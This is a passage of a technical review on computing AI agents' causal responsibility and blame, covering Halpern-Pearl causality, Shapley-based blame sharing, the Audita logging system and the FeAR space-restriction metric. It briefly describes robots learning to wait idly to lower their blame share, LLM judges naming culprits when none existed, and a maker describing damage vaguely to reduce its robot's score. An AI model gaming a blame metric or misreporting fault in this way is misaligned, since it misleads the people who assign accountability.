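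He tried this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck on a slippery road. In the actual sequence of events, the quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18 because no driver could have done much. That was too little agency to judge by, so the method varied the circumstances, for instance by removing the truck or drying the road, until the average agency reached 0.5.

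| Driver | Situations examined | Intention quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to hit the pedestrian if it could | 21 | 0.86 | Evidence of intention |
| Reckless, ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | Undecided |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | Evidence of no intention |

The verdicts match the way Cano Córdoba built the drivers, though he also chose the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. The method ignores beliefs, so a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 would appear to be speeding on purpose. He considers this acceptable when assigning accountability, because other road users face the same danger either way.

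### Learning the model from data

All these calculations need a model, and the models in the examples so far are small enough to write by hand. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) instead learns one from records of past decisions. The system stores the probabilities in a kind of circuit, which can compute how likely an outcome is, given an action, in time proportional to the circuit's size. The user can build in logical rules, for instance that a patient who skips a scan has no scan result.

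Building a causal model with utilities from these probabilities requires three assumptions. First, every record must contain the same variables. Second, the recorded context must include whatever directly influenced the decision, since otherwise the system could mistake the influence of a shared cause for an effect of the decision. For example, if doctors operate mainly on the sickest patients and the records omit how sick they were, surgery will appear more deadly than it is. Third, people must choose each action with a probability proportional to its expected utility, so that the system can infer utilities from their choices if nobody has supplied them.

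Hammond and Belle tested the system on 100,000 artificial records of lung cancer decisions, 7,446 records from a game about managing a team, and 360 answers to a trolley survey. In the medical test, patients without a certain kind of cancer spread did best with surgery, but a false positive would stop them from getting it. The system assigned a blame score of 0.013 to the less accurate scan and 0.000 to the more accurate examination. The game data did not support the assumption about utility, because players' favourite strategies were not the ones that left them happiest. Hammond and Belle suggest that players may have misreported their strategies or had too few rounds to learn what worked.

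The trolley survey had 30 scenarios, so 360 answers would come from about 12 people. Respondents could do nothing, flip a switch that worked 60% of the time, push whoever was on the side track in front of the trolley, or sacrifice themselves. In one query, the respondent's family might be on the side track while 100 people were on the main one. As the probability that the family was there rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for causing their deaths by flipping the switch rose from 0.264 to 0.554, and the blame for letting the 100 die fell from 0.153 to 0.110.

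The scores change in the right direction, but the first two are too high. If the switch works 60% of the time, flipping it adds at most 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the family's risk in one case and 0.36 in the other, and blame cannot exceed the added risk. The system seems to have estimated that the switch works about 90% of the time here, probably because few respondents flipped it in this scenario. Hammond and Belle mainly checked whether the scores were zero when they should be and rose when they should, which would not reveal such an error.

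Their measure of cost is an action's whole expected utility with the sign reversed, so it includes the lives the action saves as well as the agent's own. Self-sacrifice therefore has a much lower cost than it does for Bob. With five people on the main track and one on the side track, the system gave someone who flips the unreliable switch a degree of 0.307 for the five deaths. This is high mainly because that person could have jumped in front of the trolley instead.

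### The work of computing a verdict

Degrees of blameworthiness are easier to compute than causes. Given a list of possible situations, the time needed to compute a degree grows polynomially with the number of situations and actions. But the list can be very long, since 23 yes-or-no variables have over eight million combinations. Hammond and Belle's logical rules reduced these to 180 in the trolley survey, and reduced 4,096 combinations to 52 in the medical test.

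A program checking whether an act was an actual cause may have to try every set of facts it could hold fixed. With 40 other variables, there are about a trillion such sets. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. Deciding whether an event is part of a cause is harder, because the program must also rule out every smaller cause. The 2005 definition is also harder to compute with than the modified one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect intention to be similarly hard to determine in general, but show that the problem is manageable if the agent cares about only a few outcomes.

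These are worst cases, and the causal model for a robot in a market stall may need only a dozen variables. But a penalty used in training has to be computed at every step, perhaps millions of times, which favours using the degree of blameworthiness over actual causation.

### Whoever chooses the variables chooses the verdict

The bottle, loop and forest examples all show that a verdict can change when the modeller adds or removes a variable. The forest example is the most troubling. Suppose the model contains variables for the lightning, the match, and a fire started by the match alone. With the equations set up this way, the lightning is the only cause of the fire, and the arsonist's match is not even part of a cause. If the model instead has separate variables for a fire from lightning alone, from the match alone and from both, the lightning and the match are each a full cause.

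Halpern considers this a strength. The variables reflect what the modeller wants to know, and someone who asks only whether lightning was responsible is entitled to an answer to that question. He also argues that a model should contain some variable whose actual value shows the cause at work, as the variable for Suzy's hit does. This is a good reply when the person asking has no stake in the answer. It is weaker when a manufacturer builds the model used to judge its own robot. In that case, it would help to agree on the variables before anything goes wrong.

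Even a fixed set of variables and equations may not settle what caused an outcome. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there. The man survives. All versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of his survival, because he would have died if the poison had been there without the antidote. Most people disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. In response to such problems, Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, added a ranking of how normal different situations are. The antidote counts as a cause because of a possible world in which the assassin adds poison for no reason. A later version of this approach discards that world because it is less normal than what happened. The ranking improves the results in such cases, but the modeller has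 to supply it in addition to the variables and equations.

### A subjective price

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the effect of cost on blame is "somewhat subjective" and that N should vary with the situation. The objection is that anyone free to adjust N can justify any verdict, as Bob's case shows. The same objection applies to their probabilities and utilities. Real agents do not have complete sets of either, and people will disagree about what a reasonable person's should be. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a set of probability distributions instead of one.

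The same could be done for N. In the market stall, the robot's degree stays between 0.32 and 0.40 as N goes from 5 to 20, so a court or a designer could reach a conclusion about the robot without choosing a value for N. Bob's degree ranges from 0.05 to 0.905, so a conclusion about him would depend on the value chosen. Like the weights in a multi-objective reward, N makes a disagreement explicit but does not resolve it.

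### Carelessness and duty

A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor who never read the warnings may sincerely believe that a drug is safe. Neither deserves much blame if the formula uses their own probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that the formula works with any probabilities, and that in such cases one should use those the agent ought to have had. The doctor could have found these in the drug's leaflet, but someone has to decide which sensors a robot should have checked and what it should have learnt from them, and the definition includes no rule for deciding this.

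Duty is harder to represent, because the formula for blameworthiness treats doing nothing as an action like any other and has no term for who was obliged to act. If a lifeguard and a passing tourist both watch a child drown, and each could have saved the child with the same probability and at the same cost, they have the same degree of blameworthiness, even though saving the child was the lifeguard's job.

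Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, represent failures to act explicitly. In their logic program, an omission occurs whenever an agent could have performed an action and did not. The chain of causes therefore includes the lifeguard's failure to act, but it also includes the tourist's, along with every other action that either could have taken and did not. Picking out the omissions that matter still requires a norm, such as the conditional obligations that Neufeld and colleagues write in logic.

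Berreby and colleagues' program also distinguishes causing an event from enabling someone else's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat hurts Sam, Pat causes the harm and John enables it. Under the but-for test, both of them caused it, because removing either act would have kept Sam safe. Berreby and colleagues hold that nobody can be fully causally responsible for another person's choice, though the law may differ. John can still deserve blame for making the harm possible, and he would deserve it even if Pat had decided not to hurt Sam.

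## Dividing responsibility among several agents

When several people or machines contribute to the same harm, as John and Pat did, whoever sets the penalties needs to know how much each of them contributed. The definitions of cause in the previous section say only whether an act was a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the answer into a number, in work that dates from 2004. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

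1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's own act becomes decisive. If the act was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone. But if five of the others had voted for Mr G, the count would have been 6–5, and any one of Mr B's remaining voters could have reversed it. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an actual 6–5 win, k is 0, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1 and the five losing voters have 0. In a 1,001–0 win, each voter's degree is 1/501.

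Engineers can use the same number to measure fault tolerance. A component with a degree of 1 for keeping a system running is a single point of failure, while degrees of 1/3 mean that the system can survive any two failures. The number measures only causal responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives it had.

### Teams that work over time

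Voters all act once, at the same time, but robots in a warehouse act many times, see only part of the building and respond to one another. Changing one robot's action may therefore change what all the others do next. Explaining the team's poor average performance also requires different methods from explaining one particular accident.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares rules for dividing blame for a group's average performance. The rules come from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups divide what they jointly gain or lose. The best known is the Shapley value. To calculate it, we correct the agents' behaviour one at a time and assign each agent blame equal to the improvement that follows. These amounts depend on the order of correction, so we average them over all possible orders.

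Suppose two delivery robots could deliver ten parcels an hour if the second brought parcels to the first at a depot, but the second stays idle. The first can deliver five an hour by working alone, whatever the second does, or four by waiting at the depot while the second is idle. If it works alone, the team falls five parcels short. Correcting only the first robot changes nothing, because working alone is already its best option with an idle partner. Correcting only the second also changes nothing, because the first is not at the depot. The full improvement of five therefore comes when the last robot is corrected, whichever one that is. Averaged over the two possible orders, each robot's share is 2.5.

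| First robot's conduct | Parcels delivered | Shortfall | First robot's blame | Second robot's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Waits at the depot | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

When the first robot waits, the team loses a parcel, but the robot's own blame falls by four-fifths. This is the kind of fault Triantafyllou and colleagues mean when they report that the Shapley value does not give agents an incentive to perform well. Training on these blame values would teach the robot to wait for a partner that never comes, although the values could be defended because waiting is the robot's part in the best plan.

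The Banzhaf index, originally a measure of voting power, averages over sets of agents instead of orders. It matches the Shapley value for two agents, but with more agents the blame it assigns can add up to more than the loss. Suppose a cart of crockery rolls past three robots, any two of which could have stopped it, and none of them moves. A robot is decisive if exactly one of the other two helps, which happens in two of the four possible combinations of their choices. Each robot's Banzhaf index is therefore 1/2, and the total blame is 1.5 times the loss. The Shapley value gives each robot 1/3.

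Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule to avoid these two faults, but it assigns the agents too little blame to explain the whole loss. That is a problem for an insurer, who has to account for all of it, but less so for a designer training robots, who may care more about the incentive.

### A bodyguard who could not win

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022), a second paper by the same researchers, deals with single accidents. In such a process, each agent receives its own partial observation of the state. Its policy selects an action based on its information state, which holds whatever the agent uses to decide. The researchers convert the process into a structural causal model by giving every chance event its own noise variable. To find out what would have happened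 if an agent had acted differently, they change its action and run the episode again with the same noise, letting the other agents react.

In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in his client's water or in his wine. He chooses the water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the client dies. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because it allows the assassin's act to be held fixed. With the wine still poisoned, the client would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have saved his client.

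Ranking situations by how normal they are helped with the earlier antidote example, but it does not help here. The client survives only if the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink. If that situation counts as too abnormal to consider, even the assassin's act is no longer a cause.

The amended definition starts with a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. In this example, changing the assassin's choice is enough by itself, so the set doesn't include the bodyguard's choice. If the set contains several actions, an action is part of the cause only if its agent would have had the same information when making that choice in the altered episode. Otherwise it is a background condition.

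Suppose another assassin poisons a glass at seven o'clock, and would have done so at eight if it had still been clean. Preventing the death means changing what he does at both times. Under the but-for test, leaving the glass alone at eight is therefore part of the cause of death, which is absurd. Under the amended definition, it is only a background condition, because if he had not poisoned the glass at seven, it would have been clean at eight.

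This assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, because two things would have to change to prevent the outcome. Without his backup plan it would have been 1, so being ready to try again halves his responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by not counting an agent's own background conditions. They also take a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, counting a cause as 0 if the agent took no part in it. Chockler and Halpern's measure uses only the cause that gives the agent the highest degree.

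The researchers tested the definitions on 250 rounds of a card game, judging a team of two players that failed to win. In games where the team made 12 decisions, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly included at least two of them in causes at least half the time. Correcting such errors changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50 to 112 percentage points in the worst games, depending on the measure. The researchers judged errors by their own principle about information and did not check whether people agree with it.

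The choice of measure can matter more than the definition of cause. In one drawn game, the team could have won in 19 ways under the amended definition. Chockler and Halpern's measure, applied to this list, gives the first player a degree of responsibility of 1 and the second 1/2, because only the first could have won by changing a single card. Averaging equally over all 19 ways gives the first player about 0.32 and the second about 0.61, because more of them involve the second player's opening move.

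### Two cars on an icy junction

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) assigns responsibility for the strategies agents follow, so responsibility does not depend on how chance events turn out. In its example, two cars approach a snowy junction at right angles, and neither brakes. If they did brake, the first car would fail to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6.

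For each set of cars, the method keeps those cars' actual strategies and assumes the others do whatever they can to prevent a crash.

| Cars that keep to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley value then divides the risk. The first car adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it comes first in the order and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it comes second, so its degree of responsibility is the average, 0.64. The second car adds 0.08 or 0.4, for a degree of 0.24. The two degrees total 0.88. Neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which is the probability that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

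The first car has the higher degree of responsibility because it was better able to stop. If the second car could always stop, the degrees would be 0.4 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. It seems right that greater ability brings greater responsibility, but the rule also lowers the responsibility of anyone who drives on worn tyres. A modeller could prevent this by including the earlier decision to set out on those tyres among the driver's actions.

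Mu and Najib prove that the degrees always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents with identical effects get equal degrees, and that an agent with no effect gets 0. An agent's degree can fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, even if the broader outcome is avoidable, although they claim it cannot. Suppose a robot drives through a stall and is certain to break a vase, when going round would have spared the vase but had a 0.9 probability of breaking a plate. Its degree is 1 for breaking the vase but only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for breaking something, so a manufacturer could make its robot look less responsible by describing the damage vaguely.

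Agents may behave differently if they expect to be held responsible. Mu and Najib give each agent a utility equal to its expected payoff minus λ times its degree of responsibility, and look for a Nash equilibrium. In an example with two cars, they report an equilibrium in which the cars brake with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625. These figures are doubtful because the formulas used to calculate them make a crash impossible when neither car brakes, which contradicts the original example.

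Suppose, with the degrees calculated from the original example, that not braking saves each car time worth 1, and ignore any other harm from a crash. The first car's degree for not braking is at least 0.48 whatever the second does, so with λ at 5 it would lose at least 2.4, and it brakes. The second car's degree for not braking is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so it would lose 0.4 and save 1, and it drives on. Both cars brake only if λ exceeds 12.5. As with the ethical weights calculated earlier in the report, the penalty has to be large enough to deter the agent whose misconduct matters least.

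### A record of who commanded what

All these methods assume that everyone accepts the record of events, but after a factory accident, the robot's maker, the software supplier and the operator may each dispute the logs. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) is designed for groups of robots and language models that send each other commands. It combines a record that is hard to falsify with a calculation of responsibility.

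Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. At regular intervals, the system seals the messages with a cryptographic summary that reveals any later change. After an accident, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It tests the rest under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and scores each cause as 1/(number of events in the cause + number of facts held fixed). An agent's degree of responsibility is the highest score among the causes it took part in. Two commands that were each enough to cause the accident therefore get 1/2 each. Finally, Audita reruns the episode without each supposed cause and reports only those whose removal lowers the risk.

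Audita also needs a register of each agent's duties, because it includes a failure to act in its calculation only if the agent had a duty to act. If a lifeguard and a tourist both watched a child drown, it would include only the lifeguard's failure. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and contributed to the outcome.

Requiring both conditions protects innocent agents from being framed. An insider could program a robot to do something dangerous whenever a particular colleague sends a routine message. The message would then be a genuine cause, with a degree of 1, and no signature or seal could prevent this. But Audita does not classify the colleague as culpable, because the colleague has breached no duty. A further calculation identifies the agents whose departures from expected conduct made the message dangerous.

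In the first test, teams of language models worked on school mathematics problems, with some planted faults. The error in the table is the total difference between the degrees of responsibility a method reported and the true degrees.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
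| Audita, not given them | 0.159 |

Du and Chen describe the fall from 0.589 to 0.170 as a threefold reduction. However, they computed the "true" degrees themselves, using the same ideas of cause and duty that Audita uses. By their labels, two agents shared responsibility in 138 of the 145 failures, so a judge that names only one was almost certain to score badly. Audita's error was only about a quarter lower than the Shapley value's, and the Shapley value did better than Audita with the weakest of three language models.

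They also built the second test, CulpaBench, which has over 1,000 simulated incidents based on patterns in 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors on it, while the language-model judges averaged between 0.30 and 0.34. The perfect score mainly confirms that the program applies its own definition correctly. The results for 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault are more informative. Audita never named a culprit in these, but the language models always did, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. That is a serious weakness on almost any account of responsibility.

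Findings of culpability still depend heavily on the register of duties. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the causal facts, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases.

### Whether the shares must add up to one

Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, the degrees of responsibility of the six majority voters in a 6–5 win add up to 6, and those of the eleven voters in an 11–0 win add up to 11/6, so the degrees are not shares of a fixed total. Audita's degrees need not add up to 1 either. Mu and Najib's add up to the avoidable risk.

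A fixed total makes sense for compensation, but it can be a poor basis for penalties meant to change behaviour. If a broken plate was worth 10, the stallholder should receive 10, however many robots were involved. But suppose either of two robots could save the plate by taking a detour that reduces its own reward by 6. If they split the penalty, each loses 5 when the plate breaks, so neither takes the detour, even though it would save a plate worth 10. If each faces the full penalty of 10 whenever both fail to act, at least one will take the detour.

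Even when degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, penalties based on them can be too weak. If 1,001 agents all do something harmful and a majority would have been enough to cause the harm, a penalty scaled by 1/501 will hardly affect any of them. A designer could give every agent the full penalty for harms that the group could have avoided, but this would penalise agents for things they had no power to change.

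### When a group fails and no member does

A group can be responsible when no member is, as with the three robots that let the cart roll past. No robot could have stopped the cart while the other two stood still, so each has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 if it knew that the others would not move. Together they could have stopped it, so the group's degree is 1 if acting had no drawbacks. Mu and Najib cite Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), who use the Shapley value to distribute blame. In this case, it would give each robot 1/3. The robots' shares then add up to the group's blame, but only because the rule assigns blame to each robot for not stopping a cart that it could not have stopped without help.

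Whether that is fair depends on whether the robots could have coordinated. If they had a radio link and a shared plan for runaway carts, it is reasonable to ask what they should have done as a group. If they came from three companies and had never worked together, they may not have been a group at all. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test that could help. It treats a group as a single agent if describing the group's joint actions as rational and directed at a goal successfully predicts what the group does. One of its examples is a common design for learning systems, in which one part learns to choose actions that a second part rates highly, and the second part learns only to predict rewards accurately. The two parts together pursue the reward, although neither does so alone. The paper is about agency, however, and a group that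 passes the test might still not deserve blame.

A group can also cause harm when every member does its duty. The fault may then lie with whoever wrote the duties, or there may be no fault. Du and Chen prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, no standard based only on an agent's recorded conduct can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, find a practical version of the problem when agents from different organisations interact. Some failures arise between the agents, beyond any single organisation's controls, and some risks are not the responsibility of any existing body.

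### When the causal model is uncertain

Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty with a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thought all ten rifles were equally likely to be loaded, every marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10. Unlike the degree of blameworthiness in the previous section, this measure does not account for what the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently.

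The agents' policies may also be uncertain. If the assassin had not been watching, he would have poisoned the wine regardless, and the bodyguard could have saved his client by choosing it. The bodyguard's degree of responsibility would then be 1 instead of 0. An investigator who thinks there is a 50% chance that the assassin was watching would put the bodyguard's expected degree at 0.5. When messages are missing, Audita reports a range of degrees that covers every way of filling them in that fits the rest of the record.

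Even an investigator who knows every probability may be unable to tell whether a different action would have prevented the harm. Suppose a plate breaks half the time whether or not a robot brakes, and on this occasion the robot did not brake and the plate broke. In one model, half the plates are fragile and break either way, so braking would not have saved this one. In another, half the plates break only if the robot brakes and the other half only if it does not, so braking would certainly have saved it. Both models predict the same frequencies. Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude the second model by assuming that a different action can change the outcome only if it makes the new outcome more likely relative to the one observed. This assumption is sensible for plates, but recording more breakages would not show whether it is true.

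## Responsibility for restricting what others can do

The definitions in the last two sections assign responsibility for an outcome, such as a broken plate. On a street, people and machines constantly restrict one another's movements without breaking anything. A delivery robot that stops in the middle of a narrow pavement may leave a pedestrian nowhere to go but the cycle lane, whether or not a bicycle then hits her. Researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) measure the robot's responsibility by the share of her safe moves that it takes away.

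### Counting safe moves

*Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure (FeAR) for agents that move simultaneously on a grid. Each agent can stay where it is or move one to four squares in any of four directions. A move is feasible if it does not end in a collision, given the other agents' actions.

To score one agent's effect on another, we count the other's feasible moves twice. The first count, n_ref, assumes that the first agent made its reference move, which is the move a norm prescribes for it in that situation. The second, n_real, uses the move it really made. The score is

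FeAR = (n_ref − n_real) / n_ref,

clipped to the range from −1 to 1. (A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) George and colleagues call an agent with a positive score assertive and one with a negative score courteous. A score of 1 means that the other agent has no safe move left, and they then hold the first agent completely responsible for its path.

In the simplest example, two agents, which we can think of as cars, are in a lane with one empty square between them. Suppose the norm is that every car moves forward one square. If the front car followed the norm, the rear car would have five feasible moves: back two, back one, stay, forward one and forward two. Instead, the front car stays put, so moving forward two would cause a collision and the rear car has only four feasible moves. The front car's score is (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2.

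Clipping changes the score only for courteous moves, because an agent cannot remove more than all of another agent's options. If a robot steps aside and a pedestrian goes from one feasible move to four, the formula gives −3, which is clipped to −1. The score would also be −1 if she had gained only one move.

*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (Guenov, George and colleagues, 2026) gives the clipping function as min(−1, max(x, 1)), with the minimum and maximum reversed. The larger of x and 1 is never below 1, so this function always returns −1, which would give every agent the most courteous score possible. The correct form is max(−1, min(x, 1)), which matches the function in the group's earlier papers. The error is probably only in the printed formula, since the paper reports positive scores.

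### How the reference move brings in norms

The but-for test gives no clear answer in traffic, because even a car that stands still takes up space. The researchers therefore compare an agent's move with a reference move, which they call the *move de rigueur*. The reference moves must be consistent, meaning that nobody collides if everyone makes them. An agent that makes its reference move always scores 0 towards everyone else.

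The choice of norm can reverse the judgement about responsibility. The table shows the front car's score towards the rear car under three norms, calculated from the numbers of feasible moves that George and colleagues report.

| Front car's real move | Rear car's feasible moves | Norm: stay | Norm: forward one | Norm: forward two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back one | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Stay | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
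| Forward one | 5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |

Moving forward one square is courteous where cars are expected to stand still, neutral where they are expected to creep forward, and assertive where they are expected to go faster. People often judge behaviour this way. For example, standing still is acceptable in a supermarket aisle but dangerous in a fast lane.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for automated vehicles, is stricter than FeAR about departures from a norm. It prescribes a "proper response" for each situation and holds a vehicle that deviates from it responsible for a collision. With the same proper responses as reference moves, FeAR would give credit to a driver who deviated to leave others more room. But someone still has to write a reference move for every situation, which George and colleagues acknowledge is hard to do by hand.

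### Caught between two cars

A car's score depends on what third parties do. In another of the 2023 examples, one car follows a second towards a junction while a third comes from the side, and the norm is for all three to stay put. When the rear car sped up, its score towards the middle car rose from 0.3 to 0.7. It stayed at 0.7 whether the middle car stood still and was hit from behind, moved one square and escaped, or moved two squares and hit the third car. The middle driver's skill or luck therefore did not reduce the rear driver's score.

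When the third car stayed put, however, the rear car's score dropped to 0.4, although it drove as before. The third car was no longer blocking any of the middle car's moves, so the rear car was taking away a smaller share of the moves that remained. Walls and lane boundaries can raise the score in the same way the third car did, by leaving fewer moves available. Taking two moves from someone scores 0.2 if they have ten and 0.67 if they have three. It seems right to expect more care around people whose options are already limited.

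### From squares to continuous motion

Real pedestrians and vehicles do not choose from 17 moves, so George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) replace the moves with accelerations in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. Each acceleration has a strength and a direction that stay constant for a short period. The researchers divide a chart of strength against direction into small cells and count a cell as feasible only if none of its accelerations leads to a collision. The total area of the feasible cells replaces the number of feasible moves. In their opening example, a robot making a U-turn cuts across a pedestrian's path and she slows down for it. If both were expected to keep their speed and direction, the robot scores 0.3 towards her and she scores −0.1 towards the robot.

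This way of measuring area gives gentle accelerations extra weight. Accelerations below half the maximum strength fill half the chart, but they would fill only a quarter of the area if accelerations were drawn as arrows from a common point. The extra weight may be reasonable because people seldom accelerate as hard as they can, but a different chart would produce different scores.

The researchers worked through twelve simulated encounters. In those below, the norm was to keep one's speed and direction.

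| What the agent does | Score towards the other |
|---|---|
| Speeds up behind someone who is also speeding up | 0.5 |
| Brakes lightly in front of someone who is speeding up | 0.2 |
| Slows down while crossing someone's path | 0.1 |
| Speeds up while crossing someone's path | −0.2 |
| Speeds up past someone coming the other way, on a separate path | 0.2 |

Slowing down can be the assertive choice, because an agent that lingers at a crossing point blocks it for longer. Time to collision, a standard safety measure, cannot be used to assess the case in the last row, because the two paths never meet.

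### Judging past conduct and choosing what to do

George and colleagues suggest two uses for the continuous version. One is to work out, after an encounter, who was responsible for what. They simulated eight agents, four of which crossed one another's paths in a ring while accelerating. The scores show that each of the four was assertive towards the agent in front of it but courteous towards the one on its right, and this mutual courtesy prevented a gridlock. Without the scores, an observer might blame all four for forcing their way through.

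The score can also guide an agent's next action. The researchers took one of the four agents in the ring, had it predict what the others would do, and calculated its score towards each of them for every acceleration it could choose. Most accelerations were courteous to some agents and assertive to others, so the agent needed a rule for combining the scores. Minimising the average score, minimising the highest score (which protects the worst-affected agent) and counting the agents affected can lead to very different choices.

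This is the scalarisation problem from the start of the report, with one objective for each person nearby. Averaging the scores is flawed because FeAR treats gains and losses unequally. Suppose a swerve cuts one pedestrian's safe moves from eight to four and raises another's from four to eight. The scores of 0.5 and −1 average −0.25, so the robot would prefer the swerve to its reference move, even though both leave the same total number of safe moves. If the robot minimised the highest score instead, it would make its reference move.

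The demonstration assumed that the agent's predictions were perfect. The calculation is also too slow for a moving vehicle, so George and colleagues propose training a faster model to approximate it.

### When every individual score is zero

In one of the 2025 encounters, two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing between them. The one in the middle has no safe move left, yet both of the others score 0 because if either had held back, the other would still have hit it. The lightning and the arsonist's match raise the same difficulty.

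The scores depend on whether the agents block the same moves or different ones. Suppose a pedestrian would have ten safe moves if a robot and a van both made their reference moves, and the robot and the van do not get in each other's way. We calculate their joint score by replacing both of their moves at once.

| Robot blocks | Van blocks | Robot's score | Van's score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
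| 4 moves | 4 different moves | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 4 moves | the same 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 9 moves | the remaining 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows a gap in responsibility that appears only in the joint score. The individual scores fail in another way in the third row, where the van is held as responsible as the robot. This happens because, when no safe moves are left, any agent that could have made even one available gets the maximum score.

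Guenov and colleagues define this joint score for groups of any size and use it to distinguish several kinds of influence. An agent may restrict someone by itself, or only jointly with others, as in the second row. Its influence may also depend on somebody already in the way. For example, suppose one van blocks a gate and another stands directly behind it. Removing only the second van gives the person at the gate no extra room, but removing both gives more room than removing only the first.

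A search procedure sorts the agents into tiers. It sets aside any agent with a negative individual score, then tests the rest one at a time, in pairs, in threes and so on. It starts with the smallest groups to avoid including bystanders who happen to be in a group that restricts someone. The agents it finds form the first tier. The procedure then replaces their moves with their reference moves and repeats the search among the others.

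In the main test, a simulated robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians and collides with four of them. On individual scores, the robot restricted only three pedestrians, leaving out two of the four it hit. In the group analysis, it restricted all seven, either alone or together with one of the pedestrians. For two of the seven, no individual had a positive score, so under the older individual measure nobody would have been responsible for restricting them.

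The reference move in this test was to stand still, so a pedestrian could share responsibility with the robot just by walking. If the norm had been for people to keep walking, the test might not have produced some of these findings.

The tiers agreed closely with rankings based on the Shapley value. Guenov and colleagues suggest using the tiers to find who was involved and the Shapley value to divide any penalties. They also ran 250 randomised cases for each of three styles of movement. Joint restrictions were most common when agents crossed a junction aggressively and least common when they moved at random. They were also less common when the affected agent was farther from the others. The differences between styles may partly reflect the agents' starting positions, which were random for the aggressive agents and fixed for the others.

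All three studies used simulations that the researchers designed, and none of them checked the scores against real traffic.

### What the measure leaves out

Restricting someone is sometimes acceptable. A crossing guard who steps into the road reduces the safe moves available to every nearby driver. A robot that blocks a toddler's way to a busy road also removes moves that count as safe if no car is close enough to hit the toddler within the next few seconds. A designer can bring the guard's score to 0 by making her action the reference move. For the toddler, George and colleagues' definition allows a stricter criterion for feasible moves, such as requiring them to also avoid near-collisions or breaches of traffic rules. Both approaches require someone to decide beforehand which restrictions are acceptable.

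The count also gives every move equal value and assumes that everyone can make the same moves. A robot parked across a dropped kerb blocks one of many routes for a person on foot, but perhaps the only route for someone in a wheelchair.

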